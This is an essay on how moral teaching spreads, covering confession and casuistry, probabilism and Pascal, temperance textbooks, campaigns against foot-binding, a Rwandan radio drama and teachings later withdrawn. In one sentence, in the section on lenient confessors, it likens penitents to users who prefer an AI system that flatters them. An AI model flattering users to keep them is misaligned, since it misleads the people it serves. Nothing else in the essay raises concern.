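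Suppose a cloth merchant comes to confess before Easter. He begins with the sins he remembers. The priest then questions him, perhaps by going through the Ten Commandments or the seven deadly sins, and asks what he did, to whom, how often and why. The answers affect how serious each sin is, since stealing from a poor widow is worse than stealing the same sum from a rich man.

Priests based some of their questions on the penitent's occupation. Arruñada notes that confessors' manuals began to cover the sins of particular trades as towns and commerce grew in the thirteenth century. A priest might ask a merchant whether he gave short measure, hid flaws in his cloth, or charged more to customers who paid late. He would ask a judge about bribes.

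The priest then gives advice. If the merchant has cheated customers, he must repay them, and if he cheats mostly when business is slow, the priest may suggest how to resist the temptation. The priest next assigns a penance, such as prayers, fasting or gifts to the poor, which should suit the sin and be something the merchant can manage. Finally he pronounces absolution, which Catholics believe conveys God's forgiveness to someone who is sorry and intends to stop. He can withhold absolution, for example if the merchant refuses to repay the money.

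Arruñada, an economist, argues that secret confession to a priest can improve a person's conduct in ways that public penance and private reflection cannot. People who fear exposure may behave well only to avoid it, whereas secret confession appeals to their conscience. People judging themselves alone may make excuses or be far too harsh, and a listener makes both mistakes less likely. Priests learned to use shame carefully, so that it would motivate penitents without driving them away. Hearing secrets also gave priests an opportunity to exploit people, and the Church tried to limit this with further rules.

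Protestants and Catholics both used confession and the catechism, though in different proportions. Lutheran churches dropped penance and the annual obligation, but at first still required people to confess to a minister before Communion. A review of Susan Karant-Nunn's *The Reformation of Ritual* (1997) describes this requirement as a way of disciplining adults, who might sleep through a sermon. The Catholic Church also issued catechisms.

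### Casuistry

Priests needed a way to turn general commandments into advice for a particular merchant or judge. Confessors' manuals contained a great deal of casuistry, which is moral reasoning that applies general rules to particular cases and circumstances.

In a manual he wrote around 1216, the English cleric Thomas of Chobham discussed whether a repentant prostitute may keep her earnings. He concluded that she may, despite the familiar rule that people must give up dishonest gains. He reasoned that she had hired out her labour and the client had received what he paid for, so although she sinned by selling sex, she did not sin by accepting payment for it.

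He adds that if she used make-up and perfume to seem more beautiful than she was, she committed fraud, because the client paid for something he did not get. She may keep only what the client would have paid if he had seen her as she really was, and she owes the rest to him, or else to the Church or the poor. To use invented figures, if the client paid ten pence and would otherwise have paid two, she must give up eight.

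Chobham's answer depends on a fact that is not in the commandments and that probably only the woman knows. A catechism cannot take such a fact into account, because everyone gives the same answers. Chobham's reasoning also divides a life he considers sinful into acts that are wrong and acts that are not. Critics have often found such calculation distasteful. Arruñada, who mentions Adam Smith among them, replies that every society has to develop a moral code somehow, and that the alternative to specialists is an informal process driven more by emotion.

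Casuistry also let the Church keep control over private advice. Arruñada compares casuistry to the sentencing guidelines that limit what judges can do. Specialists worked out the rules, and priests applied them to their parishioners. Two merchants in different towns who had cheated in the same way should therefore have received similar advice. In this respect confession was as centralized as the catechism, even though the wording varied from person to person.

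### Doubtful rules and lenient confessors

Respected authors sometimes gave opposite answers to a penitent's question, and priests needed a way to handle such cases. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, proposed what became known as probabilism, the doctrine that one may follow a well-supported moral opinion even when the opposite opinion is better supported. "Probable" here meant that an opinion had serious arguments or reputable authors in its favour, not that it was statistically likely.

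Several rival doctrines set different thresholds for how strong the case for freedom from a supposed rule must be before someone may act on that case.

| Doctrine | A person may act as if the rule does not bind when that opinion is... |
|---|---|
| Rigorism, or tutiorism | certain, or very nearly so |
| Probabiliorism | better supported than the opposite opinion |
| Equiprobabilism | about as well supported as the opposite opinion |
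| Probabilism | well supported, even if the opposite opinion is better supported |
| Laxism | supported at all, however weakly |

A Catholic who cannot sleep without supper might wonder whether he must still observe a fast day. If most authors said he must, but several good ones excused him, a probabilist would let him eat, while a probabiliorist would tell him to fast. If only one obscure author excused him, a laxist might still let him eat, but a careful probabilist would not.

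Probabilism also limited the priest's authority. Many of its defenders held that a confessor must absolve a penitent who had followed a probable opinion, even if the confessor thought it was wrong. A well-informed penitent could therefore choose an opinion before going to confession.

The mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked this system in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which include comic conversations with an obliging Jesuit. In one, the Jesuit looks up whether a man who cannot sleep without supper must fast, and reads that he need not. Pascal's narrator then asks about a man who could have a light meal in the morning and supper in the evening. The answer is that he need not fast either, because nobody has to change the order of his meals.

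Pascal thought the Jesuits gave lenient advice because they wanted to guide everyone's conscience, not because they wanted to corrupt people. They believed that their influence was good for religion. In his account, most people prefer easy rules, so the Jesuits offered them lenient confessors and kept a few strict ones for those who wanted them. Penitents chose the confessors they liked, much as users may come to prefer an AI system that flatters them.

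Pascal was writing on behalf of the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement in conflict with the Jesuits, and he picked examples that would embarrass his opponents. However, there is some evidence for the mechanism he described. Arruñada, citing the historian Jean Delumeau, reports that confession declined sharply when the Church's moral teaching became more rigorous between about 1640 and 1750. If strictness drove penitents away, a confessor who wanted to keep them had a reason to be lenient.

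But competition could also raise standards. In Arruñada's account, the friars of the thirteenth century and the Jesuits of the sixteenth helped correct the laxity and ignorance of ordinary parish priests. Some penitents may also choose a confessor because he takes them seriously. The effect of competition therefore depends on what penitents want, and neither writer has much direct evidence about that.

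Defenders of probabilism relied on the principle that a doubtful law does not bind. They argued that a law binds people only if the lawgiver has made it known to them. If learned authors have serious reasons to think that no law forbids an act, then nobody has clearly made such a law known, so the person remains free to act. A confessor who insisted on the stricter view would be treating his own opinion as God's command, and might drive an anxious penitent to despair.

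This argument works best for rules that exist only because an authority made them, such as rules about fasting. It is less persuasive for acts that would be wrong even if no authority had forbidden them. Disagreement among serious thinkers about whether a practice is cruel does not reduce the harm to its victim. Probabilists recognized part of this problem and agreed, for example, that a hunter who is unsure whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a man must not shoot, however good his reasons for thinking it is a deer.

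The defence does not justify laxism, because a weak argument against a law hardly makes the law doubtful. Popes condemned several laxist claims in the 1660s and 1670s, and condemned extreme rigorism in 1690. But the boundary between probabilism and laxism was hard to enforce. Some authors held that a single respected theologian's opinion was enough to make a view probable, and with so many manuals available, a determined penitent could often find a theologian who held the opinion he wanted. Pascal's criticism is strongest here, because people who were only looking for permission could also use a doctrine meant for honest doubt.

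### Governing all by knowing each

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the term "pastoral power" for the kind of authority a confessor has. He developed the idea in lectures of the late 1970s, including one titled *Omnes et singulatim*, Latin for "all and each". In his account, a king rules a territory and demands obedience to its laws, while a shepherd cares for a whole flock by looking after each animal in it, even leaving the others to search for one that has strayed.

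Foucault argued that Christianity turned the image of the shepherd into a method of government. The pastor answered to God for every soul in his care, so he had to know each person's needs, actions and secret thoughts. He learned these things through confession, which also taught believers to examine themselves, put what they found into words and accept another person's guidance. Foucault thought that modern states later adopted similar methods for worldly purposes such as health and security.

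On this view, the pastor's care and his power are hard to separate. A priest who knows that a merchant cheats when business is slow can give him better advice, but that knowledge also gives the priest more influence over him. A preacher drilling the catechism has much less of this influence, because he can teach a whole village without learning anything about the people in it.

Foucault describes the method's aims better than its usual results. Arruñada reports that Jesuits at one New York parish in the late nineteenth century heard an average of 11,142 confessions in a year. If that is the figure for each priest, it comes to about thirty a day, and few of those conversations can have gone deep. Secrecy was another limit, because priests could not lawfully tell anyone what they heard in confession, even the bishop who could decide what they taught. The Church's rules were therefore centralized,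 but its knowledge of individuals stayed mostly with local priests.

### Confession and helping the poor

Historians have no visitation reports on whether confession improved anyone, since the conversations were secret. Arruñada tried to answer the question using James Davidson's 1994 survey of 4,554 Catholics in Indiana. Davidson asked them how often they went to private confession, prayed at the start and end of the day, attended Mass and actively worked to help the poor. He also asked how much money they had given to the Church.

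Arruñada's main analysis covers the 2,733 people with complete answers. It estimates how closely each religious practice is related to helping the poor, holding constant the other two practices as well as education, income, sex, marital status and age. Each coefficient below is the average change in an outcome, in standard deviations (SD), that goes with a one-SD increase in the practice. Standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, are in brackets. A coefficient less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

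| Practice | Helping the poor | Giving money to the Church |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | 0.132 (0.021) | 0.040 (0.017) |
| Prayer | 0.123 (0.020) | 0.051 (0.015) |
| Mass attendance | −0.010 (0.020) | 0.362 (0.015) |

Catholics who confessed more often also helped the poor more, while those who attended Mass more often did not. Mass attendance was closely related to giving money to the Church. Arruñada concludes that confession is effective at getting people to follow the moral code. He rejects the view that confession is merely a way for the Church to extract money, because it is only weakly related to donations.

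The link between confession and helping the poor is clear but small. An increase of one standard deviation (SD) in confession is associated with 0.13 SD more help for the poor, about the same as for one SD of education. One SD of confession is roughly one step on the survey's eight-point scale, such as from confessing once or twice a year to several times a year.

The main difficulty is self-selection, because these Catholics chose how often to confess. By the 1990s only about half of American Catholics confessed even once a year, so those who went often were unusual. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, which could explain why they both confessed more and helped the poor more. Helping the poor could also lead to confession, if people who volunteer for parish charities get to know the priest and then go to him to confess. All the answers are self-reported, so some respondents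 may have exaggerated both their devotion and their good works. But frequent churchgoers did not report helping the poor more, which counts slightly against exaggeration as the explanation.

Arruñada tries to correct for self-selection by using people's religious habits in childhood as an instrumental variable. This method relies only on the differences in adult confession that childhood habits predict, and it assumes that those habits affect adult generosity only through confession. The coefficient for confession then rises to 1.372, more than ten times the original estimate.

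This result is unreliable because its standard error is 0.770, so the true effect could be zero. The method also depends on childhood confession predicting adult confession well, and it barely does, with a coefficient of 0.050 and a standard error of 0.026. Arruñada describes the childhood predictors as highly significant, which is true for prayer and Mass but not for confession. The assumption behind the method is also doubtful, as he partly acknowledges, because a religious upbringing could easily make people more generous whether or not they still confess.

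That leaves the original correlation, which is hard to attribute to the priest's advice because prayer, during which nobody gives advice, is about as closely related to helping the poor as confession is. The explanation may be regularly examining one's own conduct, or simply being devout. The survey also measures what people do, not what they believe, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they accept what they are taught. A better test would need an outside event that made confession easier for some Catholics than for others, much as China's staggered introduction of textbooks gave similar students different lessons.

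## Mass moral campaigns

A moral campaign is an organized public effort, usually to change how a population treats one practice. It ends when its organizers win, lose or give up, whereas a confessor dealt with every kind of sin, in secret, for as long as the believer lived. Most of the people a campaign addresses already have settled habits and can't be sent to school. Some campaigns grow out of voluntary societies, as the antislavery movement did, and rulers launch others, as Mao Zedong did with China's Cultural Revolution.

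A campaign is public, so people who hear its message can also see how their neighbours react to it. Campaigns can therefore change conduct in a way that private counsel cannot.

### Private beliefs and perceived norms

A perceived norm is what a person thinks other people do, or think one should do. A change in perceived norms can change a person's conduct even if their private beliefs stay the same.

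Suppose ten farmers give their harvest workers spirits, though each privately considers it a bad custom. None wants to be the only one to stop, because his workers might leave. Two would stop if they expected at least two others to. Two more would need three others, and the remaining six would need four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. At present each farmer expects nobody else to stop, so all ten continue.

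Then a speaker at a public meeting convinces them that three farmers are about to stop. That is enough to make four of them stop. The farmer who needed four others sees this and joins them, which is enough for the one who needed five, and so on until all ten have stopped, though nobody's opinion of the custom has changed.

The outcome depends on small differences in what the farmers expect. If the speaker had persuaded them that only two would stop, the two least cautious farmers would have stopped, seen that only one other had joined them, and resumed the custom. Persuasion can also fail to change conduct. A campaign might convince every farmer that the custom is even worse than he thought, but if each still expects to be the only one to stop, they will all keep giving their workers spirits.

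### Temperance lessons in American schools

The American temperance movement, which opposed alcohol, put unusual faith in changing people's beliefs. Its largest women's organization, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, was founded in 1874, and most of its members could not vote. Other reformers had already called for school lessons on alcohol, but according to *Scientific Temperance Instruction in the Schools* (1961), the effort had little discipline until Mary Hunt took charge. The Frances Willard House's exhibit on the union's work with children, *1874-1892*, dates her appointment to 1879.

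In her report for 1886–87, *Scientific Temperance Instruction In Schools and Colleges*, Hunt wrote that she wanted to start with children because she thought temperance would remain a "fluctuating" reform until people learned from science that alcohol was a poison. She expected that they would then give it up and outlaw its sale. Her department lobbied one legislature after another to make the lessons compulsory. By 1889 most states and territories had done so, and by the early 1900s every state had.

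The union was a private body with no legal authority over schools, but Hunt had about as much control over the content as a ministry would. According to *Mary Hunt*, an encyclopedia entry, she sent publishers her criteria, reviewed their drafts and could in effect veto a textbook. She rejected any book that mentioned how widely doctors prescribed alcohol or implied that moderate drinking might not lead to serious abuse. The union also opposed medical use. *Alcohol* (Allen, 1900), a book from its medical department, called alcohol a dangerous and unnecessary medicine.

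E. H. Butler & Co.'s *Physiology and Health*, an 1889 textbook that Hunt supervised and endorsed, gives a good idea of what she wanted. Its chapters on bones, muscles and the heart each include a passage on alcohol and tobacco. Pupils read that a poison is any substance whose nature is to injure health or destroy life once it enters the blood, and that alcohol is therefore a poison. They also read that alcohol harms anyone who drinks it "even in small quantities", that it turns muscle into fat, and that any wine drinker who is not already a drunkard is becoming one. Each chapter ends with questions such as "Is alcohol a poison? Why?", and the text supplies the answers, much like a catechism.

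Some of this was right. Years of heavy drinking can damage the heart, the warnings about smoking look better now than they did then, and even light drinking slightly raises the risk of some cancers. But alcohol does not turn muscle into fat, and most moderate drinkers never become drunkards. The definition of poison ignores the dose, so it would also cover table salt. The book also said that a little alcohol might raise the pulse from 70 beats a minute to 75, and that the extra beats help to wear the heart out. That argument would also rule out exercise, which the book urged children to do.

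The best-known criticism came from the Committee of Fifty, a group of scholars formed in 1893 to study the effects of alcohol on society. Atwater and Billings (1903), in *Physiological aspects of the liquor problem*, published the work of its scientific subcommittee, which called the lessons "neither scientific, nor temperate, nor instructive". The subcommittee's main complaint was that the lessons confused use with abuse by teaching children to expect the effects of long drunkenness from any drinking at all. It also objected that the pupils were too young to understand the material, that teachers had to use methods they knew worked badly, and that children memorized statements their later experience was sure to contradict. It accepted that the scheme's founders were honest.

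The American Brewers' Review, in *American Brewers and the Temperance Movement, 1903* (1903), reprinted this verdict approvingly and urged legislatures to repeal the laws. Brewers had an obvious interest in repeal, but they also reprinted an Ohio newspaper editorial that identified a real risk. One textbook apparently taught that a drop of nicotine on a dog's tongue kills the dog instantly, and that every cigar puts three large drops into the smoker. A child whose father smoked a dozen cigars a day and was still alive might stop believing anything the teacher said. The editorial offered no evidence that many children reacted this way.

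The United States Senate printed Hunt's rebuttal in 1904 as *Reply to the physiological subcommittee of the committee of fifty*. According to the Frances Willard House's *1893 - 1906*, the rebuttal circulated widely and weakened the committee's attack. The exhibit also acknowledges that critics were justified in questioning some of Hunt's facts, and that conflicts of interest and irregularities in her finances came to light after her death in 1906. The campaign kept the laws it had won, even though leading scientists had publicly said that some of what it taught was wrong.

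### Drinking through Prohibition and repeal

Drinking rose as the pupils grew up, although Hunt intended the lessons to reduce it. Consumption went from about 2 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person aged 15 or over in the 1880s to about 2.6 gallons around 1910. A note in *Scientific Temperance Instruction in the Schools* attributes only part of the increase to immigrants' drinking habits. Drinking might have risen further without the lessons, so the increase does not prove that they had no effect. States introduced the lessons in different years, so comparing cohorts from before and after each law, as Cantoni and colleagues did with Chinese textbooks, could in principle show whether the lessons affected drinking.

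Support for banning the trade in alcohol grew over the same period, and national Prohibition took effect in January 1920. Former pupils were by then a large part of the electorate, and the lessons may have made some of them readier to accept a ban. But the Anti-Saloon League, a separate lobby, had also put years of pressure on politicians, and the war with Germany had made brewers, many of them German-American, easy to attack. A voter could also want to close the saloons without thinking that all drinking was wrong.

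Prohibition reduced drinking. Nobody recorded illegal sales, but indirect evidence such as deaths from cirrhosis suggests that consumption fell to perhaps a third of its earlier level, then recovered to around two-thirds by the late 1920s. In 1933, when states elected delegates to decide whether to end the ban, about 73% of votes were for repeal. Most American-born voters under fifty had been to school while temperance lessons were spreading or already compulsory. Some may still have disapproved of drinking but concluded that the ban did more harm than good. Even so, early teaching had not given temperance the stable public support that Hunt expected.

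Legal alcohol sales in 1934 came to about a gallon per person, far below the level before the First World War. The Depression probably explains some of the drop, but fourteen years of Prohibition may also have changed habits. If so, the law had a larger effect on people's behavior than temperance lessons had on their beliefs.

### Foot-binding and the mutual pledge

The 1889 textbook's warning against tight shoes also invited American children to wonder at "the folly of the Chinese", who bound their daughters' feet. By then, missionaries in China were fighting foot-binding with a technique borrowed from the temperance movement. Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that this technique was decisive.

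Footbinding began when a girl was about six to eight. An adult bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Survivors could barely walk. The custom lasted about a thousand years, and in 1835 it affected 50 to 80% of women, depending on the place.

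China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding by edict in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but failed both times. Prominent scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century without any visible effect.

In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding, for their converts. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, a pledge modelled on the American promise to abstain from alcohol. Western women set up a national society in 1895 to reach the non-Christian elite, and Chinese reformers started their own in 1897, which eventually had 300,000 members. No single authority directed these groups. The revolutionary government banned foot-binding in 1912, and unlike earlier bans, this one succeeded in many places.

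When foot-binding ended in a place, it ended quickly. Mackie reports that the proportion with bound feet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since many older women with bound feet were still alive in 1919.

Mackie explains why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so suddenly by treating it as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Families bound their daughters' feet because people took bound feet as a sign of chastity and required them for a respectable marriage. Parents who disliked the custom could not abandon it on their own without risking that their daughter would never marry.

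Invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. In a local marriage market of about 100 families, let x be the number of other families that have given up binding, and suppose that each choice has this value to a family:

- Binding: 0.2x
- Natural feet: x − 20

If nobody else has stopped, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −20, so everyone binds. The two choices are equally good when x is 25, which Mackie calls the tipping point. Above that number, each remaining family does better by stopping, and the custom collapses.

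A smaller group can benefit earlier if its members act together. If 21 families pledge, each is joined by 20 others, so natural feet are worth 0 to them, the same as binding when everyone did it. Any larger group is better off than before. But a family in the group of 21 could still get 4 by going back to binding, so families need a reason to keep their promise. The pledge gave them one because it was public, and breaking it would have damaged a family's honour. It also included sons, which guaranteed that girls with natural feet would have men to marry.

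The reformers also taught people that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world managed without it. If this lowers the value of binding by 8 and raises that of natural feet by 4, the tipping point falls from 25 families to 10, so the 21 who pledged are now enough to get the others to stop too. Teaching alone would not have ended binding. If no other family stopped, binding would still be worth more to each family (−8) than natural feet (−16), so every family would keep binding even though it wished it could stop.

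Mackie found evidence of the same trap in infibulation, a severe form of female genital mutilation. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought genital mutilation should be abolished. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to inflict it on their own daughters.

The strongest evidence against Mackie's account of China came from the anthropologist Hill Gates, who sent him her unpublished survey results shortly before his article went to press. Her respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against foot-binding. She found that foot-binding had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and argued that it declined when cheap factory goods made that work unprofitable. Mackie replied that elites and reform societies had influenced villagers indirectly. He also pointed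 out that foot-binding disappeared for good, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

Gates's findings seriously weaken the claim that the societies ended foot-binding everywhere. Their 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's around 400 million people, and the societies were strongest in the cities. However, her explanation is compatible with foot-binding being a convention. If factory cloth reduced what a girl with bound feet could earn, it made binding less valuable, as teaching did, and so lowered the tipping point. The pledges probably mattered more in the cities and the economy more in the villages.

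Some historians would credit modernization in general for the end of foot-binding. Mackie objects that urban foot-binding mostly ended between 1895 and 1912, while marriage customs changed later and more slowly. Parents still chose the spouse in 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that only poverty kept foot-binding from becoming universal, which suggests that early economic growth would have spread it.

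Mackie also predicted from his theory that pledges would help end genital mutilation in Africa. He later wrote that in 1998 he learned villagers in Senegal had come up with the pledge themselves, without knowing of his article. It had succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and nearby villages were drawing up their own. This is encouraging, though the account is Mackie's own.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

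The Chinese reformers tried to change people's private beliefs and their expectations about others at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) measured the two separately in a randomized experiment.

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed about 75% of the Tutsi minority in three months. A radio station had encouraged the killing. Ten years later, the non-governmental organization LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. The campaign was centralized because one organization controlled the script, but people chose whether to listen. The government would have censored any direct mention of ethnicity, so the writers invented two communities with a history like that of the Hutu and Tutsi. Wise characters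 explained how violence develops and how people recover from trauma. Others set an example, including a boy and a girl from opposite sides who fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, Rwandan research assistants played each group four 20-minute episodes. The groups listened over drinks, much as neighbours there usually listen to the radio. Researchers then asked every participant how much they agreed with various statements.

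The table gives the main results, with some statements reworded. The drama was meant to reduce agreement with the last statement, about mistrust, and increase agreement with all the others. The effects are in probits, a unit for comparing graded answers. An effect of 0.28 means a person who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance instead.

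| Statement | Paluck's category | Effect of the drama | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence builds up from small acts | Belief | +0.04 | 0.85 |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| Intermarriage contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| I do not tell my children to marry within our group | Norm | +0.28 | 0.01 |
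| People who disagree should speak up | Norm | +0.29 | 0.01 |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | +0.22 | 0.04 |
| It is not naive to trust | Norm | +0.14 | 0.04 |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | −0.10 | 0.52 |

The drama changed most of the answers about norms in the intended direction, but none of the beliefs. In group discussions, its listeners were more likely than the others to blame violence on "evil people", a view the writers had set out to correct.

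Conduct changed too. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and tapes of the drama, and quietly noted how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving everything to the local official, and the rest agreed. In the reconciliation groups, someone often objected that the listeners could manage the stereo and tapes themselves. Across the six pairs, Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions in the reconciliation groups and one in the health groups, and the same numbers of remarks about the group's ability to cooperate. These counts are small, but they are based on what people did when they thought the study was over.

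Paluck concludes that people who want to reduce prejudiced behaviour may do better to target norms than beliefs. Her results support this less clearly than they seem to, because her categories of norms and beliefs don match the distinction between perceptions of others and private opinions. The drama changed responses to "People who disagree should speak up", which is a moral opinion. Most of the beliefs that stayed the same were theories about violence and trauma, not views of right and wrong. Some also had little room to rise. For example, both groups already averaged 3.62 out of 4 on the statement about the gradual growth of violence. But the statement about bystanders, which is plainly moral and had more room to rise, did not change. The statement about mistrust, the clearest description of other people, did not change significantly either.

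The lessons on violence may have made so little difference because participants had lived through the genocide themselves. One said the violence had come "like a sudden rain". The experiment lasted a year and the interviews took place immediately afterwards, so it did not test whether the new norms lasted.

### When campaigns change conduct or belief

Campaigns seem to change conduct most easily when people are held back by what they expect of others and the campaign gives them good reason to expect something different. The pledge did this for families who already disliked foot-binding, and hearing the drama with their neighbours may have done it for Rwandans who already wanted to speak up. Legal penalties can also change conduct without persuading anyone, as Prohibition did for a while. But penalties work poorly when people lose a lot of social standing by obeying, which is probably why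 the Manchu bans failed and the ban of 1912 did better.

People are more likely to change their beliefs when they have no strong personal experience that contradicts the message. Chinese parents could learn from reformers that other countries did not bind girls' feet, but an American child could compare the textbook's claims about alcohol with a father who drank a little and stayed healthy. New beliefs may still not change conduct if nobody can safely act on them alone, as with the Somali students. Urban China is the most likely case of belief and conduct changing together, where the societies gave families both information and a way to act on it jointly.

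More central control did not reliably produce more change in these cases. Hunt could decide what textbooks taught across the United States, yet drinking rose. The Chinese societies were only loosely connected, and the custom they campaigned against vanished within a generation. These cases only modestly support premise H1, which is about what people believe to be right and wrong, because the best evidence concerns conduct and expectations. In Rwanda, even that evidence comes from people who listened to the drama together and could hear their neighbours' reactions. Paluck did not test the drama on people listening alone.

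## Whether what was taught was right

A campaign can change what people do or believe and still teach something false or cruel. It is hard to judge whether a campaign did so, because our own values come partly from past moral teaching. Forethought gives three explanations for the spread of liberal values that could be true even if those values were mistaken. The spread may be an accident of history that a German victory in the Second World War would have prevented. Liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

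Three tests reduce this difficulty, though none removes it: whether the factual claims behind a teaching were true, whether the instructor later withdrew the teaching, and whether the people it harmed objected at the time. Someone can apply all three without assuming that present values are correct.

### Facts that anyone can check

In 1988 the Soviet authorities cancelled final school exams in history and social studies because the textbooks were so inaccurate. *Soviet truth telling forces cancellation of exams in history and social studies*, a Deseret News report from that June, quotes the government newspaper Izvestia, which called the guilt of those who had misled generation after generation "immense". For two months, Soviet newspapers, magazines and documentaries had been exposing falsehoods in the official history. Some articles described Red Army soldiers in 1930s Ukraine shooting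 starving peasants to keep them away from rotting grain.

The textbooks' moral lesson depended on such facts, since the books taught that the Communist Party deserved loyalty partly because its collective farms had given peasants a better life. The shootings count against this even for a reader without liberal values, because the Party itself claimed to be helping the peasants. American temperance textbooks have the same fault where they based their moral lesson on false physiology.

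An objection to this test is that people can still defend a moral claim after the facts used to support it are disproved. A committed Stalinist could accept that the shootings happened and reply that rapid industrialization justified them. Many moral claims, such as that children should respect their parents, depend on few checkable facts. The test also requires evidence that the instructor does not control. A Soviet pupil in 1950 had no safe way to find out what had happened in Ukraine, so the textbook would have seemed accurate.

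Soviet schools began the next year with the old textbooks and no approved syllabus. Legras reported in *History exams target for next year* (1989) that examinations would soon return and new textbooks were on the way. Meanwhile, journalists were correcting what the schools had taught. Students were encouraged to fill the "blank spots" in their knowledge by reading newspapers, and a new book for university teachers consisted mainly of articles reprinted from the previous year's press.

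### Teachings that instructors later withdrew

An authority that teaches one thing and later teaches the opposite must have been wrong at least once. The Catholic Church's teaching on religious liberty is a well-documented example. In 1864, Pope Pius IX's *The Papal Syllabus of Errors* listed 80 propositions that Catholics had to reject. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. The table paraphrases both documents.

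| Condemned as an error in 1864 | Declared in 1965 |
|---|---|
| Everyone is free to profess the religion that reason leads them to think true | Nobody may force people to act against their religious beliefs, or stop them from acting on those beliefs within due limits |
| The Church has no power to use force | Faith must be free, so people should exclude every kind of coercion from religion |
| Some Catholic countries have wisely let immigrants worship publicly in their own way | Religious communities have a right to worship publicly, and the law must protect it |
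| It is no longer expedient for Catholicism to be the only state religion, with all other worship excluded | A state may give one religion special recognition if it respects the freedom of all the others |

The Council presented its declaration as a development of doctrine. It said the declaration left "untouched" the traditional teaching that people and societies have a moral duty towards the true religion. On this reading, the Council could deny that governments may force people to choose the right religion and still agree with Pius IX that people are not morally free to choose any religion they like. Similarly, someone may have a duty to keep a promise to a friend even though the police have no right to enforce it.

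This defence works fairly well for the first row of the table, but not for the third, because letting immigrants worship publicly is a matter of civil law. In *Development or Reversal?*, a First Things review of a book by the legal scholar John Noonan, the American theologian Cardinal Avery Dulles offers a different defence, that the Church's moral principles stay the same while the rules for applying them change with society. On that view, a Catholic monopoly may have suited the Catholic states of 1864 but not those of 1965. But the Council based religious freedom on human nature, and said that even people who neglect their duty to seek the truth keep this right. If the Council was right, people already had it in 1864. "Reversal" therefore seems the better word for the change in what the Church taught about civil law, although the Council could fairly claim that the Church had always taught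 that nobody should be forced to become a Christian.

The objection to using withdrawal as a test is that it does not show whether the old teaching or the new one was wrong. Dulles recalls in *Religious Freedom*, published in First Things, that Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre also saw a contradiction but concluded that the new declaration was wrong. The bishops approved the declaration by 2,308 votes to 70, and Lefebvre's followers eventually broke with Rome.

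Answering that question requires other evidence, such as what the earlier teaching did to people. In 1858 the Pope's police in Bologna took six-year-old Edgardo Mortara from his Jewish parents because a servant had secretly baptized him and the law did not allow Jews to raise a baptized child. His parents begged for his return, but Pius IX refused.

Outside pressure is a further complication, as it was when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy. The Japanese government withdrew its best-known moral text, *The Imperial Rescript on Education*, while the country was under American occupation. Emperor Meiji had issued it in 1890, telling his subjects to honour their parents, be true to their friends, show benevolence to all and pursue learning. He also told them to "offer [themselves] courageously to the State". According to RRCHNM, a centre for digital history, pupils recited the text kneeling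 before the emperor's picture.

*The Treatment of the Imperial Rescript on Education*, an account by Japan's education ministry (MEXT), describes how the Rescript lost its authority. In October 1946 the ministry told schools to stop reading it aloud on national holidays and to stop treating it as divinely inspired. Teachers were to draw instead on the ethical, philosophical and religious heritage of all nations. On 19 June 1948 both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed resolutions against it. According to Gotō (後藤) in *田中耕太郎と自然法* ("Tanaka Kōtarō and Natural Law"), the lower house declared that the Rescript conflicted with the new constitution, while the upper house said only that it had already lapsed and told the government to collect every copy.

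Tanaka, a Catholic jurist, presented the upper house's resolution. In 1946, as a senior education official, he had defended the Rescript's content, arguing that its virtues were common to Confucian, Buddhist and Christian ethics and that nationalists had misused it. He thought the worst mistake of pre-war schooling was teaching that these virtues were true because the emperor commanded them. Even the American general in charge of education policy called the Rescript a great document, though he said parts of it could easily be misused.

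Few people today would object to more than one or two of the Rescript's dozen or so instructions. In 2017 the Japanese cabinet said that schools could use it as teaching material in ways consistent with the constitution. The lawyers' group JLAF replied in *安倍内閣による教育勅語の肯定に抗議する* ("Protesting the Abe Cabinet's Approval of the Rescript") that the Rescript's virtues all lead up to its demand that people give their lives for the emperor's rule.

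The lawyers seem right about how the text worked in schools, and Tanaka's own criticism helps explain why. A pupil who honours his parents because the emperor says so has no reason to refuse when the emperor asks him to die. The sound instructions made the dangerous one easier to accept. Counting an instructor's correct claims can therefore overstate how good the instruction is.

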